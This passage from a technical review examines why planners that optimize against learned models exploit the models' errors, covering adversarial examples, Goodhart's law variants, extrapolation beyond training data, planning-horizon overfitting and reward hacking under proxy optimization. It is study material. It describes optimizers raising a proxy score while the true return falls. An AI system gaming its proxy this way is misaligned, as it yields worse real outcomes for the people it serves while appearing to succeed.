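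So with a linear error, a longer search becomes harmful only if the true return also stops rising, or starts to fall, while the error keeps growing. This is common in practice. A robot that has reached its goal has nothing more to gain, and a motor command that helps at moderate strength may tip the robot over at full strength. Once the true return stops rising, the search can raise the predicted return only by increasing the error.

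### What to expect if planners search along errors

On this account, a plan can fail even if every action in it looks ordinary. In the 50-number example, setting every number to 1 gives an error of 7.1 standard deviations. None of these values is unusual, and the plan is about as far from the center of the initial distribution as a typical random plan, at a distance of about $\sqrt{50}$. Best-of-N would need more than 70 billion draws for its expected error to be this large, while the cross-entropy method nearly reaches it in four rounds. Tian and colleagues found failing plans on a task where nearly all the planned actions stayed within the range of the training data. Such plans may still lie outside the data, since 50 ordinary actions can form a combination that no one recorded.

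The model's prediction for the failing plan should also look confident, because the search selects for confident predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues' network had an average confidence of 97.6% on the digits it got wrong. But confidence depends on the kind of model. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose output is high only near a particular stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Such networks generalize poorly, which is one reason engineers prefer nearly linear ones.

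More iterations and more dimensions should both produce larger errors. If each of $n$ numbers may move by one standard deviation, a coordinated change produces an error $\sqrt n$ times as large as a typical random change does. With more dimensions, the cross-entropy method also keeps its spread for longer, because selection narrows each number's spread less when more numbers contribute to the error. After thirty rounds, the error is only 3 standard deviations with one number instead of 50, and 19 with five.

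Planners that optimize the intermediate states as well as the actions have many more numbers to change. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny change to a state far from the goal could make a world model predict arrival at the goal in a single step, even with the action set to zero. They compare this to the weakness of image classifiers to adversarial examples. Gradients with respect to the actions behaved better, so during its main updates their planner ignores how the prediction changes with the input state. This difference fits the dimensional argument, but states and actions also differ in other ways. For example, a model's prediction has to depend strongly on the current state, or the model would predict the same future from every state.

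### Errors that separately trained models share

Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool a second trained on the same data, so the errors are not just independent noise from each network's random starting weights. The second network may therefore share the error that made the first favour a plan. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing the input in a direction that raises one network's output tends to raise another's.

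Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images in half and trained networks on each half. They then made adversarial examples for one network and tested them on two others, both with the original changes to the images and with those changes enlarged to 0.1 per pixel.

| Network tested | Error, original size | Error, enlarged | Error, random noise of the enlarged size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architecture, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
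| Same architecture, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fools one network transfers weakly to a network trained on other images, but a larger change in the same direction transfers much better. A planner doesn't look for the smallest change, so the results for larger changes are more relevant.

Averaging several networks helps only a little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks with different random seeds and averaged them, but the ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed against all twelve and 87.9% of those designed against one. Nguyen and colleagues averaged three networks with different architectures and still evolved images that scored at least 90% for 231 of 1,000 classes.

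Fooling images transfer less completely between networks. In a test with two photograph classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, both networks ranked the same class as most likely for 64% of the images, but both gave that class at least 99% confidence for only 6%. A second network therefore often makes the same mistake but usually assigns it a lower score, so comparing the two gives some warning.

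#### Features or bugs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace the shared errors to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), they define a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it remains so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

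$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use patterns that help predict the label, even faint ones that people don't notice. An attacker can change these faint patterns without visibly changing the image.

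To test this, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard data set with ten classes, and assigned each a new class at random. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained network classified it as the new class, then gave it that label. A person would see many wrong labels, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, they replaced every class with a fixed wrong one, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. A network trained on this version was still right 43.7% of the time.

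The alterations must therefore have carried information that also holds for real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks use the same features.

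*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the paper, shows that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have no adversarial alterations. The new network may therefore have been copying the old one through its labels. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment works across architectures, so any copying has to happen through features, as they hypothesized. In the version with random labels, only the alteration connects an image to its label, so what the new network learned can't have come from the unaltered photograph.

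In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. He constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks, and a network trained on them didn't learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

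Another objection is that non-robust features may be useful only for a particular kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built data sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on each using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that need no labels, then measured accuracy relative to a network trained in the same way on the raw images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative accuracy across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On a larger set of classes, the figures were 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Two models trained in the same way may therefore agree about a bad plan mainly because they rely on the same shortcut.

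Newer work proposes superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and a change aimed at one also affects others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that this is enough to create adversarial examples, and that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and that changing robustness changes the amount of superposition. In a standard image classifier, it could test only whether robustness affects superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability in such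 networks is weaker.

These experiments concern classifiers, but a model of a robot's dynamics also uses whatever cues reduce its training error. Suppose the recorded robot arm always slowed down just before a successful grasp. A model could learn to predict success from slow movement, and a planner could then choose slow movement without touching the object. A second model fitted to the same recordings would probably make the same mistake, though it may well not share an error specific to the first model's weights. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on one of their tasks to recorded positions that disagreed with the video, and retraining on the same records can't be expected to fix that.

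## Extremal Goodhart: plans outside the data the model was fitted to

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant split this principle, Goodhart's law, into four mechanisms in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restated them more carefully. In each, someone optimizes a proxy to achieve a goal. For a planner, the proxy is predicted return and the goal is true return.

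Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that arises because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A robot arm makes the same mistake if it slows down because slow movement used to precede successful grasps. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy to values where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds.

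Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal, so a planner that exploits errors in its own model is not a case of it. Demski and Garrabrant add that a search through a rich enough space could find candidates that are themselves agents pursuing other goals, but a list of motor commands is not an agent.

### An example without noise

Suppose a plan is a single number $u$, such as the force of a push, and its true return is $u(4-u)$. The recorded data cover $u$ from 0 to 1 evenly and contain no noise. An engineer fits a straight line by least squares and gets $\hat J(u) = \tfrac16 + 3u$, or about $0.17 + 3u$. The model's error is

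$$\hat J(u) - J(u) = u^2 - u + \tfrac16$$

Within the data it is never larger than 0.17. The line always slopes upward, so a planner picks the largest $u$ it can.

| Largest $u$ allowed | Predicted return | True return | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0 | 12.2 | 4 |

The optimizer's curse can't explain the last row, since the example has no lucky estimates to select. As in the dose example, fitting the model to a fresh data set would give the same line, and held-out data from the same range would not reveal the problem.

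Moving beyond the data increases the true return until $u = 2$, a full data-width past the last observation. After that, the true return falls. Each extra unit of $u$ adds 3 to the predicted return, while the true return has slope $4 - 2u$. The error, which is the predicted return minus the true return, therefore has slope $2u - 1$. At $u = 1$, two thirds of the predicted improvement is real. At $u = 2$ none of it is, and at $u = 3$ the true return is falling at a rate of 2 while the error grows at a rate of 5. In general, the true return peaks where the error starts to grow as fast as the predicted return.

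The peak therefore depends on how far a search travels, which is not the same as how many plans it scores. The following table shows results without the limit on $u$. The sampling planners start from a normal distribution with the same mean (0.5) and spread (0.29) as the data. Gradient ascent starts from 0.5 with a step size of 0.01, so each step adds 0.03 to $u$.

| Planner | $u$ reached | Predicted return | True return |
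|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 300 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Best of 9,000 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy method, 30 rounds of 300 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Gradient ascent, 50 steps | 2.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 steps | 3.5 | 10.7 | 1.75 |

With nine thousand random draws, best-of-N still picks a plan on the rising side of the peak in true return. A hundred gradient steps go past the peak, and the true return falls back to 1.75, its value at the starting point. The cross-entropy method stops improving early, as it did before with one-number plans. If the sampling distribution had covered only 0 to 1, the true return from best-of-N would have approached 3 and stayed there however many plans it drew.

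### Simple models and changes of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which the relation between proxy and goal can fail at extreme values. One, which they call model insufficiency, occurs when the relation is the same everywhere but the fitted model is too simple to capture it. The straight line is an example, because a parabola fitted to the same data would match the true return exactly, both inside and outside the data's range.

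Engineers can have good reasons for choosing the line anyway. If each observation had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would need about 180 observations for the estimated curvature to reach twice its standard error. With fewer, a cautious statistician would probably leave the curvature out, even though it determines what happens at $u = 4$.

In a change of regime, a relation that is correct within the range of the data stops holding somewhere outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for. In the pushing example, suppose the robot tips over at any force above 1.5 and earns nothing. A parabola fitted to the data is exactly right up to 1.5, but at $u = 2$ it predicts 4 where the true return is 0. The engineer could not discover this from data in the range 0 to 1, however much there was and whatever model they fitted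 to it.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that extremal failures often show little or no sign under weaker optimization. In the robot example, the actual return matches the prediction until the robot tips over, and then all of the predicted return is lost. The straight-line model's error shows up earlier. At $u = 2$, anyone who carried out the plan would get a return of 4 where the model predicted 6.2, and could notice the error before a longer search did any damage.

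### Two correlated variables inside a circle

Garrabrant illustrated the extremal case with a proxy $x$ and a goal $y$ that are jointly normal, except that only points inside a circle exist. Let both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5. Only about one point in 5,000 would fall outside the circle, so excluding those points hardly affects the correlation. Someone draws $N$ points and keeps the one with the highest $x$.

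Without the circle, $y$ averages $0.8x$ at a given $x$, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With the circle, $y$ can't exceed $\sqrt{25 - x^2}$. At $x = 3$ this ceiling is 4, well above the average of 2.4, so it makes almost no difference. The ceiling drops below the unrestricted average when $x$ passes $5/\sqrt{1.64}$, or about 3.9. At $x = 4$ the ceiling is 3 and the unrestricted average is 3.2, and the points that remain inside the circle average 2.6. At $x = 5$ the only possible value of $y$ is 0.

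| Points drawn | Proxy of the chosen point | Goal of the chosen point | Goal if there were no circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

With unlimited draws the goal falls to 0, which is no better than a point picked at random. But the decline is very slow. Going from ten thousand draws to a billion lowers the goal by only about a third, so a best-of-N planner might never run into serious trouble. A search that can steer toward a high proxy would reach the edge much sooner. The peak also comes much later if the circle is larger. At radius 6, the line leaves the circle at $x = 4.7$, a value more than thirty times as rare as 3.9.

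### Other causes of a peak

Extremal Goodhart predicts that true return rises with search strength, peaks and then declines, and that the peak moves if engineers change how far plans can go from the data the model was fitted to. The decline alone is weak evidence for extremal Goodhart, because several other mechanisms also cause it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimizing a proxy can eventually lower the true return even without a fitted model. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and true returns are both linear functions of the frequencies. If the two returns increase in roughly similar directions, a search that climbs the proxy from the interior at first raises both. When the search reaches a face,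 it has to move along that face to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true return. As in Garrabrant's circle, the fall comes from the limit on what is possible. Across small simulated environments such as grids and trees, true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, and this was less likely when the two reward functions were more alike.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), heavy-tailed error can also make the goal fall under stronger optimization, when extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal. The earlier example with a few very noisy plans also showed a decline, even though every prediction in it was unbiased. A convincing test for extremal Goodhart would therefore hold the number of candidates fixed, vary how far from the data they can be, and check whether the peak moves.

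### What counts as outside the data

When each plan is described by one number, a plan is outside the data if its number is smaller or larger than all those in the data. The usual generalization to more numbers uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. It consists of every weighted average of them. A prediction inside the hull is called interpolation, and one outside it is called extrapolation. Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to this distinction.

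Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that the definition breaks down when the inputs consist of many numbers. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point from the same ball almost surely falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones unless

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

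As a rough guide, the formula gives about 670,000 recorded plans when each plan has 50 numbers, and about $10^{13}$ when each has 100. The counts are this large because a new plan is outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the recorded plans in even one direction. With 1,000 recorded plans of 50 numbers each, about one new plan in ten would fall outside the recorded range of at least one number. The hull also limits every weighted sum of those numbers.

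Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained network's internal description of a million training photographs, 512 numbers per image, and looked at a few of these numbers at a time. With 10 numbers, 90% of new test photographs fell inside the hull, but only 26% did with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Networks still classify new photographs well. If extremal Goodhart meant leaving the hull, nearly every plan would qualify, good or bad, so the concept would not explain why some plans fail.

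One reply is that the numbers describing an image are highly redundant. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the last hidden layer of several image classifiers from 128 numbers to eight, or even four, while preserving their accuracy. In this compressed space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull.

He then kept 16 numbers, which left about half the test images inside the hull and half outside, and checked which images the networks got wrong. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than whether an image was inside the hull, which was not a reliable guide. The networks usually got images just outside the hull right, and were more likely to fail on images inside it that were far from any training image. This fits the remark in *Over-parameterization* (2022) that all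 test images lie outside the hull, but only to a limited extent.

Researchers who optimize over fitted functions have met the same problem, and they restrict the search to a "validity domain" where they trust the function. They have used the convex hull of the data for this since the 1990s. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that the hull may be too restrictive in high dimensions and discusses enlarging it. In the pushing example, enlarging the range by 1 allows the best plan and enlarging it by 3 allows the worst, and we can't tell from the data which margin is right.

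#### Distance and its limits

Distance to the nearest recorded plan is a better criterion than the hull, but it can miss plans with large errors. The earlier plan of 50 numbers, all equal to 1, has a large error but lies no further out than a typical random plan. Random plans in that example spread equally in all directions, so this plan's expected distance to the nearest recorded plan is the same as for any other plan that far out. It is unusual only in the one direction that affects the error, and an engineer who knew that direction could correct the model.

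Measuring how far a plan's predicted outcome is from the training data can also miss failures. Tian and colleagues measured this distance for the predicted final state of each failing plan. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, 95% of these states were as close to the data as a real image would be, because the planner had searched for predictions that looked like success. Limiting each action to its recorded range removed only some of the failures.

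#### A matter of degree

A different approach compares how often the planner picks a plan with how often that plan occurs in the data. Let $p$ be the distribution of plans behind the data and $q$ the distribution of plans the planner ends up choosing. Suppose the model's error $e$ averages zero under $p$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the expected disappointment is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) e\right] \le \sigma \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

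by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The quantity $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is zero if the planner chooses plans exactly as often as they occur in the data. It grows as the planner concentrates on rare ones, and it is infinite if the planner can choose plans that never occur there.

For best-of-N with candidates drawn from $p$, $\chi^2$ is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, or roughly $N/2$. The expected disappointment is then at most about $12\sigma$ for 300 candidates and $67\sigma$ for 9,000. These limits are far above the $2.9\sigma$ and $3.8\sigma$ that normal errors would give, but they hold without assuming that errors are normal or independent of true return. If the planner can choose plans that $p$ would never produce, the divergence can be infinite, and the bound then no longer limits the expected disappointment. An infinite divergence doesn't mean that the plan is bad, since a planner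 that always chose $u = 2$ would have one too.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on a similar idea. It defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earned. For example, in a traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive in a typical human way. When a program optimized speed directly, the correlation broke down and commutes got worse than under the base policy. The paper proves that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence from the base policy's states and actions guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Using this definition requires choosing a base policy, but not drawing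 a sharp boundary around the data.

### Disputed borders between the categories

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish useful cases but don't fully formalize the problem. Later papers define the categories differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) attributes most of the decline it measured in true scores to extremal Goodhart. It also calls Goodhart adversarial when the optimized policy manipulates its own proxy, with no separate agent involved.

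There is also a case for leaving regressional Goodhart out. With normal noise, the expected true return stays the same fraction $k$ of the prediction, so no regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed and often occur together, but argue that defining them separately is still useful.

The circle shows how regressional and extremal Goodhart can combine in one result. Among a million points, the chosen one has a proxy value of 4.2 and a goal value of 2.4, a gap of 1.8. At a proxy value of 4.2, noise alone would leave the goal at 3.4, so regressional Goodhart accounts for about 0.8 of the gap. The other 1.0 is extremal and would disappear without the circle. Someone who knew only the 0.8 correlation could correct for the regressional part in advance but could not foresee the extremal part.

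## Planning horizon and the number of available policies

A very flexible curve fitted to a few data points matches those points closely but predicts new ones poorly. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy is to restrict the choice of curves. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, argued that planners overfit in the same way. A planner chooses among policies instead of curves and judges them by a model estimated from limited data. The more policies it can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that happens to suit the model's errors. Planning less far ahead can lower this risk.

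### Why a longer horizon makes more policies available

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a planner looks ahead. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. If every reward is 1, the return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The task fixes one discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, for evaluating the final policy, but the planner can use a lower one while it searches.

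When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the model predicts about later states. As $\gamma$ rises, the best policy can accept a smaller immediate reward in return for larger predicted rewards later. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one action gives 0.5 less immediate reward than another. Later rewards can offset a gap of at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so no model can make the action with the lower immediate reward optimal until $\gamma$ reaches one third. Above that, a wrong prediction about later states can be enough to change which action the planner chooses.

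Jiang and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and counted the policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. If no state has a tie for the highest reward, the count is 1 at $\gamma = 0$. The count never falls as $\gamma$ rises, and unless every state offers the same top reward, it eventually reaches at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies that pick one fixed action in each state. They prove this lower bound by constructing transition probabilities for each policy under which following it leads permanently to the state with the highest reward, and any other action leads permanently to a worse one.

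Such worlds are contrived. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) counts the distinct optimal policies found in ten-state problems with randomly generated transition probabilities. The estimated number, $11e^\gamma - 10$, rises smoothly from 1 at $\gamma = 0$ to only about 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### The two costs of choosing a horizon

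Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the model is estimated from $n$ observations of each action in each state. Write $\Pi_\gamma$ for the set of policies that can be optimal at $\gamma$. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, the regret from any starting state is at most

$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\eta}}$$

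A planner with a shortened horizon ignores later rewards, which causes a loss that disappears when it uses the full horizon. Errors in the model cause a second loss, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. An intermediate horizon can therefore give the lowest total loss, and more data should make the best horizon longer.

The second term resembles the optimizer's curse. Because the errors influence which policy the planner chooses, the proof has to bound the error on every policy in $\Pi_\gamma$ at once, which it does by adding up their probabilities of a large error. The number of policies corresponds to $N$ and appears under the square root of a logarithm, as in the bound $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ on the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Here too, similar policies share errors, so the number of policies overstates the number of independent chances for a large error.

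The number of policies matters little in a small problem. With 10 states, 2 actions and $\eta = 0.05$, going from one policy to all 1,024 raises the square root by 43%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the factor in front by 100, because returns over more steps are larger and one-step errors accumulate. With 1,000 states, going from one policy to all of them would raise the square root about eightfold. It is reasonable to call this overfitting, but most of the penalty on long horizons in the small problem does not come from the number of policies.

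The bound is also too loose for choosing a horizon. Arumugam and colleagues calculated it for their ten-state problems with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. Below 50,000 observations of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at $\gamma = 0$, and above 900,000 it is lowest at $\gamma = 0.99$. In simulations, however, intermediate horizons perform best even with far less data.

### How the best horizon changes with data

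Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, again with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 recorded trajectories of 10 random actions. They then found the best policy for each estimated model at eleven discount factors and computed its true return. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which is an effective horizon of less than three steps in problems with a horizon of 100. The best horizons are probably so short because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the current choice soon stops mattering. They would be longer in a maze.

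In another version, every action in every state had the same number of observations. As $\gamma$ increased, the chosen policy's predicted return kept rising, while its true return rose and then fell. Because the data covered every action and the estimated transition probabilities were unbiased, chance errors alone caused the decline. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that, with equal normal noise, drawing more candidates never hurts on average. Extra candidates don't change the existing estimates, but a longer horizon changes all of them because it gives more weight to later rewards, which are harder to predict.

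A similar pattern appeared in a planner that had an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulated trajectories. Jiang and colleagues gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision in a game about collecting rocks. An intermediate search depth scored highest each time, and the best depth grew with the number of trajectories. More trajectories improved the planner's estimates, as additional data would.

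### Three ways to restrict the planner

Arumugam and colleagues call the problem planner overfitting and extend the argument to any restriction on policies. Let $b$ be the best policy overall and $b'$ the best policy in a restricted set $\Pi'$. If the planner picks the policy in $\Pi'$ with the highest predicted return, then

$$\text{regret} \le [J(b) - J(b')] + 2\max_{\pi \in \Pi'} |J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)|$$

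Shrinking the set of available policies can raise the first term and lower the second. The first of three methods tested for shrinking it was a lower discount factor, which reproduced the earlier results.

The second was to plan as if some fraction of the actions would be random. This makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model's errors. On the ten-state problems an intermediate fraction worked best, and the best fraction fell as the data grew. The results for the discount factor showed nearly the same pattern in reverse. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the random actions may simply shorten the effective horizon by making later states less predictable.

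The third was to use a smaller neural network for the policy. They recorded 40,000 episodes of 200 steps from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, and trained a small model on them. They then trained policies inside the model, varying the policy network's hidden layer from 1 unit to 2,000. Larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units their scores in the real game fell. Chance errors from scarce data were probably not the main problem, because the model had only two 32-unit hidden layers and was trained on eight million steps. The larger policies may have found combinations of actions that the model overrated, or reached states that the recordings didn't cover, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

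Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that planning with a lower discount factor $\gamma_p$ gives the same policy as keeping $\gamma$ and blending all the learned transition probabilities with one common distribution, which gets weight $(\gamma - \gamma_p)/\gamma$. The common distribution adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it can't affect the choice. Shortening the horizon is therefore like assuming that actions influence the next state less than the data suggest.

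Lowering the discount factor resembles the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't add more caution where data are scarce. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action tried 10 times gets one and an action tried 1,000 times gets 100. A Bayesian with the same prior for every action would add the same number to each, so the prior would count most for the actions with the least data. In Rathnam and colleagues' tests, adding a fixed number everywhere worked better than lowering the discount factor.

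### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The bound of Jiang and colleagues covers errors that arise from sampling. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* allows any difference between the model and reality. Exploitation in its sense, a reversed ranking, requires two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions, such a pair exists unless the model and reality rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The pair can be found within any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some stochastic policy and every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. The set of all policies qualifies, and so does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best.

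An invented game shows why reversals are so common. The player lands in room 1 two thirds of the time and in room 2 one third of the time. In either room, the right choice earns a reward of 3 and the wrong one earns nothing. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability $p$ of choosing correctly in room 1 and the probability $q$ of choosing correctly in room 2. Its true return is $2p + q$. Suppose a learned model has the two rooms' frequencies swapped, so that it predicts $p + 2q$. Raising $p$ by 0.1 and lowering $q$ by 0.1 then raises the true return by 0.1 but lowers the predicted return by 0.1. For example, the policy with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$ has a true return of 1.6 and the one with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.6$ has a true return of 1.4, but the model predicts 1.4 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

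The gradient of each return is the direction in which small changes to the policy raise it fastest. If the gradients of the true and predicted returns point in different directions at some policy, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the two returns rank the policies before and after that step in opposite orders. The proof must also show that if the gradients point in the same direction throughout a small region, the two returns rank all policies the same way. This follows because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies.

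#### Finite lists of policies

The theorem does not cover a planner that compares a fixed list of policies, and whether such a planner encounters a reversal depends on the list. In the room game, the model correctly ranks a policy that is always right against one that is always wrong, but it misranks a policy that is right only in room 1 against one that is right only in room 2.

Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that for almost any finite list of policies, some imperfect reward function ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair, for example by tying two policies whose true values differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for world models. It has three policies, one that always earns the reward, one that never does and one that sometimes does. Every possible model ranks these three in the same order,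 so no model can give a different ranking without reversals, and none can be exploited on this list. The counterexample therefore shows that the guarantee fails for world models, but it does not show that finite lists allow exploitation. The paper leaves open which conditions would restore the guarantee.

#### Whether a planner meets the reversal

A model can reverse a pair of policies without causing the planner to choose the worse one. In the room game, the policy $p = q = 1$ has the highest predicted return and is also the best policy in reality, so regret is zero even though the model reverses infinitely many pairs.

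A planner that climbs the predicted return in small steps also does no harm along the way. The two gradients are 37 degrees apart, and a small step along the model's gradient raises the true return whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees. About a fifth of steps in random directions would move the two returns in opposite directions, but a planner doesn't choose its steps at random. Predicting harm would require knowing where the search goes and how the two gradients compare there, especially near the end, when little real improvement is left. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the reversal, which may be too small to matter.

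### A safe horizon

To deal with size, the paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts a reversal only if both differences in return exceed it. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

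$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, this is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. A simpler but stricter rule in the paper, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10.

The formula rests on a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, which limits how far a model can misjudge any one policy. In the worst case, the agent sits in a state that pays 1 forever, while the model predicts a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing. With an effective horizon of $h$ steps, the true return is $h$ and the predicted return is

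$$\frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

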